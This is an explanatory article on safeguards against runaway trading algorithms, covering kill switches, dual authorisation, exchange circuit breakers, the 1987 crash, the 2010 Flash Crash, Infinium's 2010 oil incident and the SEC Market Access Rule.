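# Kill switches and two-person authorisation in automated trading

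## How an automated order reaches the market and where it can be stopped

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell securities without a person approving each order. Before it took hold in the 2000s, clerks took most orders by telephone, wrote them down and passed them on by hand. According to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), a person at every step looked at the order, knew the current market price, and could judge whether someone had made a mistake.

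Programs took most of those people out of the path, so a faulty program can send many orders before anyone notices. A runaway algorithm is a trading program that keeps sending orders its operator did not intend. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the example of a malfunctioning program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If two minutes pass before anyone notices, the program has placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

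Some safeguards work by stopping trading quickly. The best known is the kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders at once and, in most designs, blocks new ones. Other safeguards deliberately slow people down. Under two-person authorisation, also called dual control, four-eyes or maker-checker, an action takes effect only after a second person approves it. Where each safeguard belongs depends on the route an order takes, which one small order can illustrate.

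### Inside the broker

A customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares of a company at $20. The broker's system records the full order, called the parent order. An order for all 1,000 shares on one exchange might push the price up, or there might be too few sellers there, so a routing program splits the parent into smaller child orders, say ten of 100 shares each, and sends them to exchanges. The program adds up the purchases as they are reported and should stop sending orders when the total reaches 1,000.

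Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after its router kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The trader and the broker's technical staff can stop the order here by shutting the program down. How long this takes depends on how quickly they notice the problem and act. They know the most about what the customer wanted, but they may know less about what the program has done, because the figures on their screens often come from the malfunctioning program itself.

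Each child order must then pass the pre-trade controls, automatic checks that run before an order reaches an exchange and add very little delay. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, describes the usual ones. A maximum order size catches "fat finger" errors, such as typing 100,000 instead of 1,000. A price tolerance rejects an order too far from the current market price. A maximum intraday position caps how much a trader or firm may accumulate during the day.

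The checks differ in what they can catch. A size limit of 5,000 shares applies to each order separately, so any number of 100-share child orders would pass. A position limit can stop them if it counts waiting orders as well as shares already bought, as FIA recommends. If the limit is 1,000 shares and the program has bought 600 and has orders waiting for another 400, an eleventh child order is rejected. But a firm that trades through several systems may have no single accurate figure for its position, and FIA describes this limit as no more than a "speed bump". The limit on repeated executions is probably the best control for a runaway program. It counts how often a strategy fills an order and re-enters the market without human intervention, and disables the strategy when the count reaches a set number.

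A pre-trade control can be a hard block, which the trader cannot override, or a soft block, which holds an order and shows a warning until the trader dismisses it. The same numerical limit can be set up as either type.

Under "direct market access", customers enter their own orders, which pass through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange. Under "sponsored access", the orders bypass those systems and go straight to the exchange. Before the SEC's 2010 rule, some brokers allowed sponsored access with no checks at all, and SEC staff worried that these brokers might not even know what was trading under their names. The rule made pre-trade checks compulsory and, with narrow exceptions, put them under the broker's exclusive control.

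Trading firms have an incentive to cut pre-trade checks because the checks take time. Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology vendors, and most of the trading firms that built their own systems admitted applying fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies to save time. Some brokers relied wholly on the exchange's checks. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and every exchange in the study had seen at least one errant algorithm. The sample was small and is now 14 years old, so the proportions can't be applied to today's market, but firms still have an incentive to save time.

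### At the exchange

The exchange can check the order again before matching it with a seller. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) passes all orders through its risk checks, whether or not a firm has set any limits there. A firm therefore gains no speed by leaving the optional limits blank, according to a notice published by the SEC.

Rule 7.19 of the *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* lets a firm set a daily dollar limit on its combined purchases and sales, including unexecuted orders. For example, $12,000 of shares bought and $8,000 of waiting orders use up $20,000 of the limit. The firm also chooses in advance what the exchange does automatically when the limit is reached. The exchange can notify the firm without stopping any orders, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel the waiting ones. Even the last option leaves in place orders meant only for the opening or closing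 auction, which the firm must cancel with a separate instruction.

This gross limit counts every purchase and every sale. The thresholds that exchanges proposed after Knight are based instead on net notional exposure, which is the absolute dollar value of the net position bought or sold in each security, added up across all securities. A firm that has bought $12,000 of one stock and sold $10,000 of another has a net notional exposure of $22,000, because positions in different stocks do not offset each other. Purchases and sales of the same stock do offset each other, so a program that repeatedly buys 600 shares at $20 and sells them at $19.99 uses up the gross limit quickly and loses money each time, while its net exposure keeps returning to zero.

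The kill switch supplements these automatic limits, but a person has to trigger it. At NYSE, the firm that entered the orders can tell the exchange to cancel them, block new ones, or both. Its clearing firm, the member responsible for settling its trades, can do the same if the first firm has authorised it. The exchange can act very quickly once it receives the instruction. The delay comes earlier, while somebody notices the activity, works out whether it is really wrong, and decides whether to stop it. FIA regards the kill switch as a last resort, for use when other measures have failed or are not feasible, and suggests that good pre-trade controls at every level might make it redundant. That seems optimistic for a fault that nobody foresaw when setting the limits.

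A firm whose network has failed may be unable to send any instructions, so exchanges offer cancel on disconnect, which cancels a firm's open orders when its connection is lost. An exchange can detect the loss through heartbeats, short messages sent at fixed intervals to show that a connection is alive, and it decides how long a silence counts as a disconnection. Cancel on disconnect does not stop a runaway algorithm with a working connection, because the heartbeats continue along with its orders.

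Exchanges can also stop everyone at once with a circuit breaker, which halts or pauses trading in one security or a whole market, usually after a price move. The exchange doesn't need to know whose orders caused the move, but the circuit breaker also interrupts firms that did nothing wrong. It also misses a program that builds a position slowly. One exchange told the Chicago Fed researchers that it could detect an out-of-control algorithm if the price moved significantly, but not if the algorithm added to its positions little by little.

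The exchange sees all the orders a firm sends to it, but not the parent order behind them or the child orders sent elsewhere.

### After the trade

Suppose sellers fill six of the ten child orders. The exchange reports the trades to a clearing house, which for US shares is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). NSCC becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and guarantees settlement (SEC, 2026). It must now pay the sellers of the 600 shares, and the broker or its clearing firm must pay NSCC. Exchanges have policies for invalidating some erroneous trades, but the decision is theirs, and a firm cannot count on it.

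NSCC's longer clearing hours began on 28 June 2026. It now clears from Sunday evening to Friday evening, and its guarantee applies to overnight trades immediately, according to A-Team Insight's *NSCC Goes Live with 24×5 Clearing*. A firm whose programs trade overnight therefore needs someone who can stop them during those hours.

People watching at this stage can no longer prevent the purchases already made, but they can stop further ones. Their main tool is the drop copy, a separate feed from the exchange that reports a firm's orders or trades independently of the system that sent them. If the router's count stands at 600 and the drop copy shows 700, the count is wrong. This comparison is less useful when the feed is slow. The Chicago Fed researchers found that in 2012 some exchanges delivered drop copies within microseconds and others at the end of the day. FIA now asks for delivery as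 close to real time as the technology allows.

The clearing firm has the strongest motive to watch, because it bears the risk for the firms whose trades it clears. NYSE gave this risk as its reason for offering its controls to clearing firms as well, in a filing that the SEC (2020) published. But a clearing firm may see only part of a trading firm's exposure, because the trading firm can clear through several brokers and trade on many exchanges. The Chicago Fed study found that at times no single party could see a firm's full exposure.

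From 2014, the National Securities Clearing Corporation's (NSCC) Limit Monitoring tool let members set limits on trading that had already reached the clearing house, and alerted them as they approached those limits. The tool did not block trades, and NSCC did not require members to act on alerts. Most members did not use it or did not rely on it much, and the SEC (2024) approved its retirement. By then exchanges offered their own order limits and kill switches, which can keep an order out of the market.

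### Cancelling orders and closing positions

Somebody at the broker now decides that the purchase was a mistake and uses the kill switch. The program has bought 600 of the 1,000 shares ordered, and orders for the other 400 are waiting at exchanges. The switch cancels the waiting orders, but somebody still owns the 600 shares already bought.

Selling the shares the program has already bought takes new orders, at whatever price buyers will pay. If the price of 600 shares falls from $20 to $19 before they are sold, the owner loses $600 despite the kill switch. Selling a large enough position also drives the price down. Someone has to decide whether to sell now, sell slowly or hold, and unlike stopping the program, this is a trading decision.

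A stop can also prevent a firm from reducing its risk. A firm that has told NYSE to block its new orders can still cancel old ones there, but it cannot send an order to sell the 600 shares until the block is lifted. Some kill switches therefore accept orders that reduce risk and refuse those that add to it, an option that FIA includes in its description. The exchange then has to work out which orders reduce risk, and it may get this wrong if it sees only part of the firm's trading.

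### Four decisions and how many people each needs

Deploying a program, overriding a block, stopping trading and restarting it are separate decisions. They differ in how much time the firm has to decide and in which mistake would do more harm, so a firm that applies one approval rule to all four will handle at least one of them badly.

Deployment leaves the most time for review because no orders are going out yet. Two-person authorisation suits this stage, since a review delays release by minutes or hours, while an error that slips through will repeat at machine speed. However, Chicago Fed researchers found that a few firms altered old code and had it trading within minutes. At one firm, someone fixing the fault behind a runaway algorithm introduced the bug that caused the next one. The Chicago Fed recommended access controls defining who may develop, test, modify and release an algorithm.

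Overrides are harder to handle, because a customer may be waiting and the market may be moving. The trader who wants the order to go through is also the person least likely to see a reason to stop it. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, publishes guidance drawn from its inspections on a page titled *Market Access Rule*. It commends firms that make staff record why they released an order from a soft block and have a supervisor review those reasons separately. A review after the release may improve the trader's habits, but it comes too late to stop that order, so only approval beforehand counts as two-person authorisation. FINRA is firmer about raising a credit limit during the day. It faults firms that don't obtain approval before the change or don't return temporary limits to their old values.

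One person should be able to stop a program alone, because on the SEC's figures each minute spent looking for a second signature lets out another 60,000 orders, worth $360 million. It also helps if several people can each stop it independently. FIA suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk should be able to operate a firm's own switch, and that a trader should not be able to undo a stop imposed by the broker. Stopping can leave the firm exposed if it cancels an order meant to limit a loss on something the firm already owns, which is why FIA wants cancel on disconnect to remain optional. But a needless stop usually costs less than a runaway program, and a firm can reduce accidental stops by registering who may use the switch and having the system warn them of the consequences. FIA asks exchanges to do both.

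Once trading has stopped, most of the urgency has passed. Restart authorisation is the approval a stopped system needs before it may trade again. Whoever gives it should check whether the cause has been found, and the person under pressure to resume should not decide alone. NYSE's rule provides only partial protection against this. After an automatic block, the exchange will not let a firm back in without that firm's consent, and it requires the clearing firm's consent only if the trading firm has arranged for this. The clearing firm's consent does not apply when a firm has blocked itself with the kill switch, and NYSE lets that firm reverse the block on its own instruction.

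## Market-wide trading halts after October 1987 and the Flash Crash of May 2010

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Its worst one-day loss in the 1929 crash was 12.8%. President Reagan gave a task force chaired by Nicholas Brady 60 days to find out what had happened. Its report, usually called the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), recommended a market-wide circuit breaker, among other measures.

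### How selling rules fed the fall

Pension funds and other large investors used portfolio insurance to limit their losses. They used models to decide how many shares to sell as the market fell, typically more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. Despite the name, nobody had agreed to cover the losses, and the strategy worked only if somebody else bought the shares at close to the current price. A single fund could reasonably count on that, but by October 1987 funds with $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were following similar rules, and they would all be selling at once if the market fell.

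Bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers started the decline the week before. By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10% in three days. Under their models, the funds should have sold at least $12 billion (20% of $60 billion) by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

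Portfolio insurers did much of their selling in Chicago, in index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index such as the S&P 500. Their sales pushed the futures below the value of the shares in the index. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, then bought the futures and sold the shares in New York, which spread the fall there. They sent their share orders as "programs", batches covering many companies, through DOT, the NYSE's automated order system. On the Monday, arbitrage programs sold $1.7 billion of shares and other programs, mostly portfolio insurance, sold $2.3 billion, together almost a fifth of the exchange's sales. One institution sold 13 batches of nearly $100 million each.

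These programs produced the instructions their users had asked for, and people could still depart from them. The insurers sold only a small fraction of what the formulas called for. The trouble came from many investors following similar rules in a market too small to absorb their combined sales. A kill switch inside one firm would have helped little, because no firm had much reason to think its own program was faulty.

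### The Brady report and the first halts

The Brady report made five recommendations. One agency, probably the Federal Reserve, should oversee matters that affected shares, futures and options together. The three markets should share a clearing system, and their margins (the deposits that investors put down) should be consistent. Regulators should be able to see who had traded and when. The exchanges should agree on circuit breakers in advance and coordinate them.

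The report argued that a "time-out" in trading would let firms settle what they owed and check that everyone was solvent. It would also give people time to evaluate prices and calm down, and if the exchanges published the imbalance between buy and sell orders, investors looking for bargains might buy. Writing halts into the rules would also remind investors that they could not always sell huge amounts quickly, which might discourage them from using strategies like portfolio insurance.

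The insistence on coordination came from the effects of delays in DOT. After about 2 p.m. on the Monday, these delays discouraged arbitrageurs, who had been selling shares and buying futures, from sending share orders. Their withdrawal reduced the selling of shares, but it also reduced the buying of futures, which fell to 20 index points below the shares. The gap frightened off potential share buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. On Tuesday the NYSE barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage. Futures fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., when the futures market halted for 50 minutes.

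In May 1988 a government working group proposed the first market-wide halts. If the Dow fell 250 points, trading in shares, options and futures would stop. If trading resumed and the total fall reached 400 points, it would stop again for two hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility*. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the halts were for extraordinary events in which the market seemed to be breaking down, and he hoped never to see one. The exchanges adopted the halts that year. A two-hour halt gave a fund manager time to look at the order imbalances, telephone a bank and decide whether the prices made sense.

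According to *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), the 250-point trigger then equalled a fall of about 12%. Duffy was executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the main market for S&P 500 futures. A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises, so 250 points is 12.5% of 2,000 but about 3% of 8,000. The halts were first triggered on 27 October 1997, and the exchanges then replaced the fixed-point triggers with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%.

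### The sell order of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash that September.

The report describes a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, the most heavily traded S&P 500 futures, as a hedge. It gave the order to a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the program's target would be 1,800, and if panic then pushed volume up to 60,000, the target would rise to 5,400. On an earlier occasion, the same investor had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to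 sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the program ran from 2:32 to 2:51 p.m.

High volume was a poor sign that the market could absorb more selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and hold small positions, were passing contracts to one another. The joint report called this "hot potato" trading. Each pass added to the volume, so the program tried to sell more, but it didn't bring in an investor who wanted to keep the contracts.

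Other firms bought the falling futures and sold shares or SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500. This link between the markets had also spread the selling in 1987. Meanwhile, buyers withdrew. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures trading records, quotes the joint report's finding that by 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts of E-Mini buy orders were waiting, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Waiting orders to buy SPY had shrunk to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level.

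The program's share of the blame is less clear than the usual account suggests. Between 2:32 and 2:45 it sold about 35,000 contracts. According to figures from the joint report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), investors selling for longer-term reasons, including the one running the program, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while similar buyers took only about 50,000. The program therefore accounted for less than half of that selling. *The Flash Crash* also concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the fall, because they traded on 6 May as they had on the three previous days. In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers had named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as primary contributors. The evidence suggests that the fall came from programs behaving normally, or at least as instructed, in a market that had run short of buyers.

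No market-wide circuit breaker stopped the fall. According to Duffy, the Dow fell just under 10%, and even a 10% loss would not have halted trading at that time of day, because only the 20% trigger still applied.

### The five-second pause

CME had its own, more sensitive mechanism, Stop Logic, to deal with chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. When there are few buyers, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

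According to Duffy's testimony, the E-Mini was trading just under 1,070 index points at 2:45:27. Several sellers took it down to 1,062, where a stop order for 150 contracts pushed it to 1,058.25. That set off a second stop order of the same size, which took it to 1,056. Within about half a second the price had dropped 12.75 points, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices had widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5.

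Under Stop Logic, the exchange stops matching orders for a few seconds if the stop orders would trade at a price past a set threshold, which was 6 points for the E-Mini. During the pause, firms can cancel or change their orders and enter new ones, except for market orders, which accept whatever price is available. This lets buyers place orders without the price falling further. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused the E-Mini for five seconds. It reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

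CME Group (2010) credited the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the rally, although it had an obvious interest in saying so. Slides by SEC and CFTC staff (2010) also date the rebound from the pause. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, according to an FIA report on the CFTC staff's data. The timing makes it plausible that the pause helped, but this was one event, and nobody can know what the price would have done without it. In Duffy's own account, several firms bought at 1,056 and absorbed the sales, but it is unclear whether they began before or after the pause.

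Duffy compared the futures market with the share market, which had no Stop Logic and where individual shares kept falling for minutes after futures had started to recover. This is useful evidence, but the futures market was also much deeper, and the share market's rules were inconsistent. The NYSE slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on, so orders went to places with fewer buyers. Some trades took place at stub quotes, token prices as low as a penny that market makers posted only to meet an obligation to quote. Duffy blamed the inconsistent rules for making the falls in some shares worse, a problem the Brady report had warned about 22 years earlier.

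A five-second pause gives people very little time to assess and respond. According to the joint report, in a summary reposted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), a pause lets participants "reassess their strategies" and lets algorithms reset their parameters. Resetting algorithms seems more realistic in five seconds, though a trader already watching the screen might have managed to enter an order. The large seller did not stop to reassess. Its program still had more than half its order to sell and kept selling until 2:51, while returning buyers drove the market's recovery.

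### Single-stock pauses and price bands

After the May 2010 crash, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" to give markets time in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. In June 2010 the SEC approved a pause for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that every US exchange had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. This dealt with the inconsistency between exchanges, but the pause came too late for people who had already traded at the bad price.

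The exchanges therefore proposed a replacement in April 2011, called limit up-limit down. It prevents trades outside a band around each share's recent price. According to the LULD Plan's official overview, the band is a percentage above and below the average price over the preceding five minutes. The percentage depends on the share's tier.

If a Tier 1 share, such as one in an S&P 500 company, has averaged $25 over the past five minutes, its price band is 5%, according to the broker City Index. The upper limit is $25 × 1.05 = $26.25 and the lower limit is $25 × 0.95 = $23.75. A seller cannot accept $20, even if the only remaining buyer is offering that. When the price reaches a limit, the share enters a "limit state", in which trades inside the band can continue. If the price has not moved back within 15 seconds, trading pauses. A brief gap in the orders can therefore pass without a halt,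 while the pause after a longer one gives people time to look at what has gone wrong.

The band moves with the average price. If the share's five-minute average drifts down to $24, the limits become $22.80 and $25.20, allowing a trade at $23 that the first band would have prevented. This is sensible when bad news justifies a lower price, but it means the bands, like other circuit breakers, have little effect on a program that moves prices slowly. The price-based pauses in force in August 2012 did not stop Knight's router.

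### What halts cost

A halt prevents people from selling shares or hedging their risks. If they expect one, they may rush to sell before it begins and so push the price towards the threshold that triggers it. The Brady report contains a possible example from 19 October 1987. The Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950 between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m., and the last 100 points came after reports began to circulate that the NYSE might close. Portfolio insurers were selling heavily over the same period, so the reports may have contributed little to the fall.

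The report's figures on Nasdaq, where dealers traded shares by computer and telephone, better illustrate the drawbacks of automatic stops. To protect dealers from losses, Nasdaq's small-order systems automatically stopped trading in a share when its buying and selling quotes met or crossed. On 19 October these systems could not trade the 50 largest Nasdaq shares for an average of 43% of the time, and 53% the next day. Small investors' orders piled up. When the systems resumed, some executed these orders in batches, at prices that could be very different from those the investors had seen when they decided to trade.

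Halts in one market also make it harder to trade in another. On 20 October the main index option traded freely for only 52 minutes, and its volume fell to 42% of normal. According to the report, market makers might reasonably have been unwilling to take on positions when trading was so intermittent. Halts are meant to attract buyers, but they can drive away some of the firms that normally buy.

On Monday 24 August 2015, share prices kept falling after a pause 60 times as long as the five-second one in 2010. Overnight, CME did not let its index futures fall more than 5%, and if they were stuck at that limit shortly before the share market opened, it halted them until the opening. The E-Mini reached the limit, and CME paused it from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. SPY then opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, according to an SEC staff note (2015). Some of that fall may have been a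 justified response to bad news, which no halt should be expected to reverse. The pause also closed the main futures market in the last five minutes before the opening, when traders would have wanted its prices most. Two cases can't settle whether pauses work, but they count against treating the 2010 rebound as typical.

The Brady report answered the objections to trading halts by arguing that markets under enough pressure will halt anyway. In October 1987 DOT's printers couldn't keep up, telephone lines jammed and some dealers stopped answering. Investors couldn't get out of their positions, even though no rule had stopped trading, and nobody could tell them when trading would resume. The report argued that planned and coordinated halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

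This is a good argument for having halts, but it helps little in choosing the threshold. Gould (1988), a Treasury under-secretary, warned Congress that narrow limits that often shut the market would be self-defeating, because prices must be able to reach new levels. The thresholds have still narrowed. CME's daytime limits on S&P 500 futures were 10%, 20% and 30% at the time of the Flash Crash. By March 2020 the limits for some US share-index futures were 7%, 13% and 20%, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020).

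## The first runaway algorithms inside trading firms and the Market Access Rule of 2010

Three months before the Flash Crash, a program at Infinium Capital Management, a high-frequency trading firm, mistakenly bought about $355 million of crude oil in under half a minute. A market-wide halt offers little protection against a fault this fast at a single firm. Infinium's own automatic limits also failed to stop the program.

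### Infinium's oil algorithm

Infinium designed the program to trade an oil fund against crude-oil futures, contracts for 1,000 barrels each. The fund's price follows the oil price, so the firm hoped to profit when either the fund or the futures moved first. Its protocol required three phases of testing for new algorithms, including trading in a simulated market and six to eight weeks of back-testing on past market data. On 3 February 2010 the developer was "live-testing" the program, in the words of CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) against him. The final version dated from the night before and had one to two hours of back-testing, according to CME Group's separate *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) against the firm.

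The program started at 1:26:28 p.m. Chicago time and sent 6,767 orders in about three seconds, each to buy one contract. By 1:26:52 it had bought 4,612 contracts for between $76.67 and $77.45 a barrel, and the other 2,155 orders never traded.

Three automatic controls should have stopped this early. One capped the size of each order, but every order was for a single contract. Another capped how much the strategy could buy or sell in total, but its values were meant for the fund, and somebody had configured the program the wrong way round, to trade crude against the fund. A cap of 5,000 units, for example, would allow $200,000 of fund shares at $40 each, but $385 million of crude at $77 a barrel, because each contract covers 1,000 barrels.

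The developer was relying on the remaining control, which was supposed to shut down trading at 10 fills a second and had worked many times before. This time it did not stop trading, even though Infinium averaged about 190 fills a second. CME gave no reason for the failure.

The configuration error therefore both caused the unwanted buying and disabled the cap that should have contained it. A limit that depends on the same assumptions as the program is likely to fail with it. More back-testing might not have caught the error, because a strategy can perform well on past data and still go live with the wrong settings. A simulated run with the live configuration would have been more likely to catch it. Neither notice mentions anyone approving the launch. A second person who asked for the test records would have found at most two hours of back-testing, when the protocol required at least six weeks.

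How the program stopped is less certain. Reuters' *Runaway algo shows new rules needed* (2010) reported that it was shut down five seconds after it started. A trading-forum post, ASusilovic's *Infinium Capital´s odyssey into HFT Oil ETF/Oil Futures arbitrage* (2010), reproduces more of the agency's reporting, which drew on letters from Infinium's lawyer and a developer's notes. These describe 2,000 to 3,000 orders a second until the firm's own order router "choked". The rate fits CME's figures, although the post gives 4,612 as the number of orders sent, while CME gives it as the number filled. If the notes are right, an overloaded router may have limited the damage more than any of the controls did.

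Shutting down the program may not have stopped the buying. CME's count of purchases covers the period up to 19 seconds after the reported shutdown, and orders already waiting at the exchange could have filled in that time.

Infinium sold most of the oil within minutes in large block trades. According to the forum post, it lost $1.03 million, or about 22 cents a barrel. Oil fell more than $5 over the next two days, according to Finextra's *HFT firm's faulty algo blamed for oil price surge*. If the firm had kept the contracts, it would have lost roughly $23 million. Cayman Compass' *Oil trading mayhem investigation* suggested that the program might have set off that fall, but the program bought for only a few seconds, which is a weak explanation for a two-day decline.

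CME fined Infinium $350,000. It fined the developer $50,000 and barred him from trading on its platforms for 25 business days, although he had no responsibility for the safety system that failed. Both settled without admitting or denying the violations. According to the notice in the firm's case, one employee entered orders under another's user ID while reducing the position. A firm can't enforce two-person authorisation if employees can use each other's IDs.

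### A fault that came back after three weeks

Another of Infinium's trading systems had malfunctioned on 7 October 2009 and sent orders in error. The firm verbally told its traders to disable the function responsible until a planned software overhaul. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) on the 2009 incidents, the firm did nothing more, and the system malfunctioned again on 28 October.

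This time the system entered an order to sell 136 futures on the Nasdaq 100 share index. It then repeatedly raised the quantity and cut the price to whatever buyers were offering, so each change led to immediate trades. Within four seconds the order had grown to 1,086 contracts. The system entered about 55 more sell orders, and in seven seconds it sold 6,958 contracts while the price fell from 1,716 to 1,687.75. A check applied only to new orders would have missed much of this, because the first order started at a modest size and grew through changes.

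CME fined Infinium $500,000 for the October malfunctions, more than for the oil incident. The firm had known about the fault for three weeks but had left traders able to restart the function. If it had disabled the function in the software and required someone else's approval to turn it back on, the second malfunction would have been much less likely.

### What trading firms and exchanges told the Chicago Fed

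Infinium's oil trades came to light after they moved a major market. Many faults never come to light, so the Chicago Fed's interviews usefully supplement disciplinary notices. *How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2012) describes nine firms in three cities that traded mainly their own money. An earlier paper by Clark and Ranjan, *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2011), covers five exchanges. The same project included five brokers and four clearing organisations.

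Six of the nine trading firms, or two-thirds, reported runaway algorithms, including firms that "got caught up in" somebody else's. One of the six noticed that its orders were filling unusually fast and realised that another firm's program was on the other side of the trades. It added a delay of 5 to 10 seconds whenever its orders filled too quickly. At another firm, a program failed to log confirmations of its sell orders, so it kept sending more. The firm's separate risk system detected this within seconds and shut down trading. Unlike Infinium's position cap, this check still worked when the program's own records were wrong.

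The exchanges had no standard definition of an out-of-control algorithm, so their answers are harder to compare. One said such events were extremely rare. Another had seen none since 2008, when a firm's program traded with itself 10,000 times. A third reported a few a year, and a fourth said that runaway algorithms or clearly erroneous trades occurred daily in thinly traded options. The fifth couldn't give a figure. The interviews show that runaway algorithms were a familiar problem, but not how often they occurred.

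Nearly all the trading firms had the basic controls, while the exchanges had fewer of those that add up a firm's exposure.

| Control | Nine trading firms | Five exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | All | All |
| Price range for orders | About half | Four, with a similar feature at the fifth |
| Limit on orders or messages in a given time | Most | All |
| Maximum position during the day | All | One, as an option |
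| Credit limit in dollars | All but one, for every account | One |
| Kill button | All | Three |

The exchanges' controls had gaps because a share exchange cannot see what a firm has bought or sold elsewhere. But staff at one exchange said that some trading firms had no pre-trade controls of their own and relied entirely on the exchange. Staff at another exchange, which let market makers set their own limits, said that most set them too high to give any protection.

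The trading firms' controls were also less complete than they appear in the table, because none of the nine firms applied every check to every strategy. Skipping a check saves time, which matters because when several firms see the same attractive price, only the first order to arrive gets it. A firm that adds a check can therefore lose trades to one that doesn't. The Chicago Fed found that some brokers advertised how quickly they checked customers' orders, which created similar pressure among brokers. Trading firms themselves suggested that exchanges apply the same checks to everyone, as NYSE now does. Their suggestion is a strong argument for compulsory controls.

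A few firms had dealt with incentives internally. At one, only traders could turn programs on, but risk staff and others could turn them off. Another kept trading staff away from the risk controls and made each head of trading personally liable for breaches of the limits. It had once charged a desk head for an entire loss, and it did not let desk heads share in profits made by breaking a limit. A third firm gave higher limits to the traders who made the most money, which gives the most room for error to the people colleagues may be least likely to question.

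FIA published recommendations on risk controls for trading firms in November 2010, and the Chicago Fed researchers used them as part of the baseline for their questions. When CME's panels set Infinium's fines, they took into account that the firm had since brought its controls into line with the best practices of FIA's trading-firm group. Infinium had set up a committee from several departments to oversee quality assurance and risk, adopted written procedures for developing, testing and introducing its systems, and added tools to monitor its strategies. These steps were sensible, but Infinium had already had a testing protocol in February 2010, and written procedures help only if something prevents a developer in a hurry from skipping them.

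### The Market Access Rule, provision by provision

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in the same month as FIA's recommendations, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to a securities exchange or similar trading venue, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. It does not cover futures, so it would not have stopped Infinium's oil orders. The CFTC, which regulates futures, adopted its own risk-management rules for futures brokers in April 2012.

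The rule requires firms to establish, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, and it also sets more specific requirements.

A broker must set a credit or capital threshold in advance for each customer and for itself, and must reject any order that would exceed it. The SEC said that brokers should count orders when they are entered rather than when they trade. If a customer with a $10 million threshold has entered orders worth $9.9 million, of which only $2 million have traded, the broker must reject a further order for $200,000. If the broker counted only completed trades, it could accept another $8 million of orders, and all the open orders might fill within seconds.

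The Market Access Rule requires brokers to block erroneous orders by rejecting those outside appropriate limits on price or size, "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time", and those that appear to be duplicates. The short-period check matters for a program like Infinium's, since 6,767 one-contract orders can each be harmless but absurd together. The rule does not define a short period or give figures for price and size, so a broker could choose limits that catch typing mistakes but miss a stream of small orders.

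The Market Access Rule requires a broker to block orders that fail any regulatory requirement that must be met before entry, including orders in securities that the customer may not trade. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved in advance may use its trading systems. Surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade, so they have a chance to notice a fault that the automatic checks missed.

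The Market Access Rule requires a broker's risk controls to be under its "direct and exclusive control". A customer may supply the software but cannot set or relax the limits. The main exception lets a broker assign certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the ultimate client better. The broker providing access must keep the financial checks, which are the credit thresholds and the checks for erroneous orders.

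The Market Access Rule requires the broker to review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year and document the review. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This makes it harder for senior managers to treat the controls as a purely technical matter, though the chief executive signs without knowing what software developers will install later in the year.

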